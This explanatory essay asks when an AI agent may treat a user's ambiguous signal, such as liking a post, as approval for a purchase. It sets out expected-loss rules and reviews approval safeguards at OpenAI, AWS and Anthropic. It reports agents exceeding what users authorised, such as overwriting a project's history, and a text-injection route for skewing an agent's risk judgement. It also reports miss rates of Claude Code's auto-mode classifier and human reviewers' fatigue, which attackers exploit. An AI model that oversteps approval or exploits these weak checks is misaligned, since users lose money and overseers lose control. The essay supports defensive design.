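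Each of these doubts lowers the chance that the action was approved. Suppose there is a 98% chance that Maria sent the signal, a 90% chance that she meant yes if she sent it, and an 80% chance that the agent has the right action if she meant yes. The chance that she approved this action is then 0.98 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 71%. A perfect fingerprint check would raise it only to 72%, so a developer who adds the strongest login check available may fix only the smallest of the three problems. A clear description of the action would raise it to 88%.

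### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule can help the agent decide whether to ask. Let p be the probability that Maria approved the action, L the loss if she didn't, and c the cost of asking her, including her time and annoyance. If the agent acts without asking, it loses (1 − p) × L on average. If it asks, it loses c. It should therefore act without asking only if

(1 − p) × L < c

For example, if p = 0.95 and c = $0.10, the limit on L is $0.10 ÷ 0.05, or $2. The agent can send a $1 tip without asking, because the expected loss is 5 cents. It should ask before making a $5 purchase, because the expected loss is 25 cents and asking costs 10 cents.

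The rule holds only if Maria always answers, and answers correctly. If asking prevents only a share r of the mistakes, it saves r × (1 − p) × L, and the agent should compare that with c instead. When r is one half, the price above which asking is worthwhile rises from $2 to $4. A $3 purchase is then no longer worth asking about, but it is as risky as before, so the agent should find a better question or not make the purchase.

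The rule also assumes that Maria loses all of L. If she could resell an unwanted $5 token for $3.96, she would lose only $1.04, and the purchase would pass. A developer shouldn't count on being able to resell obscure tokens, which may have no buyers.

The agent can also ignore the like, in which case Maria loses at most the benefit of a purchase she wanted. When people like friends' posts about tokens, p may be very low. It was about 4.5% in the made-up example of an agent that bought a token after every like. If a wanted purchase is worth $1 to her beyond its price, ignoring the like costs her 4.5 cents on average, while asking costs 10 cents and buying costs about $4.78. The agent should therefore do nothing, or at most add the token to a list she can check whenever she wants.

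### Forgers choose the valuable actions

A developer who finds that 95% of past likes were real approvals would be wrong to use that figure for every action, because p depends on L. People probably like posts by accident about as often whether the action is small or large, but a forger has much more reason to fake approval for a $1,000 transfer than for a $1 tip. Honest users also make far more tips than large transfers.

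Suppose that in one year an agent's users approve 10,000 tips of $1 and 100 transfers of $1,000, and that forgers send five false likes for tips and 25 for transfers. Then p, the share of likes that are genuine, is 99.95% for tips but only 80% for transfers. If the developer pools all the likes, p is 99.7% and the expected loss on a transfer appears to be $3, when it is actually $200.

Forgers can also stay under the limit. If the agent never asks about $1 tips, a thief with Maria's session can send himself a hundred of them. L should include everything the agent has paid on unconfirmed likes since her last confirmation. With a $2 limit, the agent would then ask her about the second tip.

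A forger may even be able to change the agent's estimate of p. If a language model reads a post before judging how risky the purchase is, text in the post can make the purchase look harmless. For this reason, AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business for companies that build agents, recommends using fixed rules for the final decision on risk. Those rules can use the type of action and details such as the time of day, how often requests arrive and where they come from. For example, a like at 3 a.m. from someone who is normally asleep at that hour would count against the purchase, however harmless the post made it look.

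### Refusing, asking, preparing and undoing

Refusing by default works well when Maria can easily try again. If her agent ignores a real like, she can like the post again tomorrow or open the shop herself. Refusing is a poor default when a delay would cause harm, as with a rent payment or a fare that expires at midnight. An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an automated check can block an action, and the agent is then told to find a safer path without evading the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user.

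A separate confirmation is a second approval, collected through a channel that neither the agent nor the first sender controls. Of these responses, only this one can settle who sent the signal, and it can also settle the other doubts if the prompt describes the action. One example is ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November 2026. The user reviews the merchant, items, total and card before a payment, then authorises it with Face ID or Touch ID, according to *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of OpenAI's release notes. The agent never sees the real card details.

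Confirming approval through a second channel fails if both channels share a weak point. Doug and Mira, for example, suspected that an account had been stolen and checked by messaging that same account. Similarly, a code sent to Maria's phone doesn't help if the thief has the phone. Maria may also be asleep, or so used to confirmation prompts that she approves them without reading.

The agent can instead prepare the action without carrying it out, for example by filling a shopping basket or drafting an email. Maria then needs only one tap to finish, and if she never wanted it, she has lost nothing. But some preparation has effects of its own. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), an earlier version of the company's published rules for its models, a user asks about a tax credit, and the model finds a page that tells visitors to put their social security number into a web address.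 Just opening that address would give the number away, even though the model wouldn't be buying or sending anything in the usual sense.

If an agent can undo part of a task, it can start with that part. In another example from the same version, a user asked the model to delete old promotional emails, and OpenAI preferred an answer that offered to archive them so that the user could recover them. Summer Yue would have lost much less if OpenClaw had worked this way. The approach fails when a step is reversible only in theory. A deleted post may survive in screenshots, and Maria can get a refund on a refundable ticket only if she remembers to cancel it in time. OpenAI therefore preferred steps that the model could reverse itself to steps that the user would have to reverse.

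### Waiting, and what silence proves

The agent can also announce the purchase and wait: "I'll buy $5 of this token in ten minutes unless you reply stop." This barely inconveniences Maria if she wanted the token. But her silence is hard to interpret, because she may agree, be in a meeting, or have turned her phone off.

Let s be the probability that she would see the message in time and cancel a purchase she didn't want. If she never cancels one she did want, the chance that she approved it, given her silence, is

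p after silence = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − s))

If p starts at 0.8 and s is one half, silence raises p to about 0.89. If each question costs 10 cents, the agent should then act alone only on amounts below 90 cents. If s is 0.9, p rises to nearly 0.98 and the limit to about $4, which is still too low for the $5 token. The agent learns almost nothing from silence at 3 a.m., when s is close to zero, or when a thief controls the account that receives the message. Waiting therefore gives little protection against such thieves, although they are the people it most needs to stop.

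Silence therefore doesn't count as Maria's consent, just as the pre-ticked box in the Planet49 case didn't count as the user's. If no reviewer answers in time, AWS recommends passing the request to someone else or falling back on a safe option. The safe option is normally to block the action, as OpenClaw does.

Waiting is reasonable when Maria has already given standing permission, as with a tipping app, because the agent then doesn't need to infer anything from her silence.

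### OpenAI's Model Spec

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI issued a new version of its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. The new version is based on five values, and Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. To be faithful in this sense, a model should understand what people want, beyond obeying their literal instructions, and use judgement where its understanding is incomplete.

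An agent could misuse that idea by reasoning that Maria likes this founder, has money to spare and would probably be pleased to own his token. But the new text, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, also tells the model not to treat its prediction of what a user might decide as a decision she has already made. Similarly, p is the probability that Maria approved the purchase. The probability that she would approve it if asked may be much higher, which is a reason to ask her.

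Several examples in the new version concern the limits of what a user has agreed to. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who lets the model pay a supplier's recurring invoices below $5,000 without asking. If the supplier's bank details change, the model has to stop. The amount is still within the limit, but changed bank details are a common sign of fraud, so p has dropped sharply.

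In another example, the model books a business trip to London. It first proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, and must then stay within both even if exceeding them would serve the user better. A third user tells the model to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means, but the airline waives it only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family, so it must report that it failed and ask whether the user will pay.

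The model also has to check with the user when a request conflicts with something she said earlier. If she has asked it to stop her from ordering sweets on impulse and then asks for a chocolate cake, it asks her once to confirm, and places the order if she does. It doesn't ask if she orders cupcakes for her child's class, because her earlier request didn't cover those.

An agent can have good reason to ask a question even when the instruction is clear, if the possible loss is large. In one example, a user tells the model to find a nearby restaurant and order chicken pad Thai for less than $20. The model notices in an old order confirmation that the user has a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants it to mention the allergy and ask whether to add a note for the restaurant. thezvi accepts the general point but finds the example odd, because pad Thai normally contains peanuts and someone with that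 allergy would be unlikely to order it.

OpenAI also now lets users switch these precautions off if they do so explicitly. Controlling side effects used to be a "root" rule, which users can't override, but is now a user-level rule. thezvi regrets the change, though he reports an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. A user could reasonably tell her agent to stop asking about small purchases, but a like on a post about a token is too vague to count as such an instruction.

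All of this describes OpenAI's aims. The company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated guidelines, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### How Claude Code's auto mode reads approval

Anthropic has measured how often software misjudges approval. Claude Code used to ask its user before running commands or changing files. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a mode in which a second language model, the classifier, makes most of those decisions. Reading files and editing files inside the project need no check. For riskier actions, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages the agent has read, so their text can't influence its decision.

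The classifier's instructions treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. For example, "clean up my branches" (parallel versions of a program's code) doesn't authorise the agent to delete a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an order to fix it.

The classifier has a fast first stage that flags suspicious actions and a slower second stage that reconsiders them. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. The second stage cut that to 0.4% but let more dangerous actions through. In 52 real cases where an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, the share that the classifier missed rose from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate for overeager agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7%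 of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but misjudged whether the user had authorised it. For example, a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent overwrote the project's history. In other misses, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. An agent that buys a token because Maria liked a post about it makes the same mistake. Anthropic tried to correct the classifier's errors by rewriting its instructions, but every change did more harm than good.

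An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, found far more misses. It used 128 prompts in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, the possible damage or the level of risk was not. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that, of the 253 actions that followed, auto mode let through 81% of those it should have stopped and blocked about 20% of the harmless ones. Some of the misses were file edits that never reached the classifier, but the classifier also missed 70% of the dangerous actions it did check. The prompts were deliberately vague, and the test came before Anthropic strengthened the system in the summer of 2026, so 81% is not an estimate of the miss rate in ordinary use today. The test does suggest that a classifier is least reliable when approval is ambiguous, which is when a check is most needed.

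Auto mode also does not establish who sent the approval. The classifier treats any message in the user's name as the user's own, so instructions typed by a thief would look fully authorised.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve everything stop reading, so asking the user every time is not a reliable fix for software that misjudges approval this often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. The high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands were probably safe. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they seem to look harder at a question about the whole task, though some may reject a plan only to change a detail.

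An experiment gives better evidence. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers who knew only that they were joining a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command, which would not run, appeared in place of an ordinary prompt. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same.

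The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also commissioned the study while it was preparing to make auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands, they would still miss more than half.

These figures can stand in for r, the share of mistakes that a question catches. With p at 0.95 and a question costing 10 cents, it is worth asking a perfectly attentive user about any purchase over $2. If she catches 17% of mistakes, the threshold is about $12, and if she catches 5%, it is $40. Purchases are easier to judge than commands, so Maria would probably catch more mistakes than these figures suggest. It still matters that the threshold rises as she catches fewer mistakes, because each unnecessary question makes the next one less useful.

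People who tire of prompts also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. This is probably the best argument for fewer prompts. Comparing auto mode with a user who carefully reads every request may be unrealistic.

Fewer prompts save time as well. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions, and that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck when sessions last for hours or run in parallel. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than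 the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work.

The argument applies only partly to likes. Auto mode can compare an action with written instructions, but a like contains no words. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, whereas Maria can't reverse a payment on a blockchain. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in its earlier account it described auto mode as no replacement for careful human review of such systems.

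### Choosing which questions to ask

AWS tells companies to save human review for decisions where it can change the outcome. As a starting point, an agent can read information freely but needs one person's approval for low-risk changes and stricter approval for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by impact and reversibility into those the agent may take alone, those it must report and those it must get approved.

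Treating every payment as high-risk makes sense for a company's accounts but would ruin a tipping app. Reporting suits tips better. Maria could get one message each evening listing the day's tips, and she would notice a strange pattern without having to approve anything.

Limiting the number of questions an agent asks also protects against attack. According to HackerNoon's *The Oversight Fatigue Problem*, the software-security organisation OWASP lists overwhelming the human reviewer as a tactic, in which attackers use harmless requests to get people into the habit of saying yes before a harmful one arrives.

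Advice differs on whether a request for approval should include the agent's reasoning. AWS wants reviewers to see it, warning that they can't judge an action properly if they see only the proposed action. Anthropic hides the agent's reasoning from its classifier, and the approval-card tests by Kodathala and colleagues supported leaving it out for hurried approvers. The two positions are compatible if trusted software supplies the context. Maria could then see that the like came at 3 a.m., that she has never bought from this founder and that the fee is 1%, without reading the agent's case for buying.

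If a user's like is unclear overnight, her agent can prepare the purchase and ask her at breakfast instead of waking her. It can ask about the night's other unclear likes at the same time. If an interruption is valued at 10 cents, asking about six likes together costs less than 2 cents per like. Each purchase should have its own button, because with a single "approve all" button she could spend $30 with one tap while half asleep.
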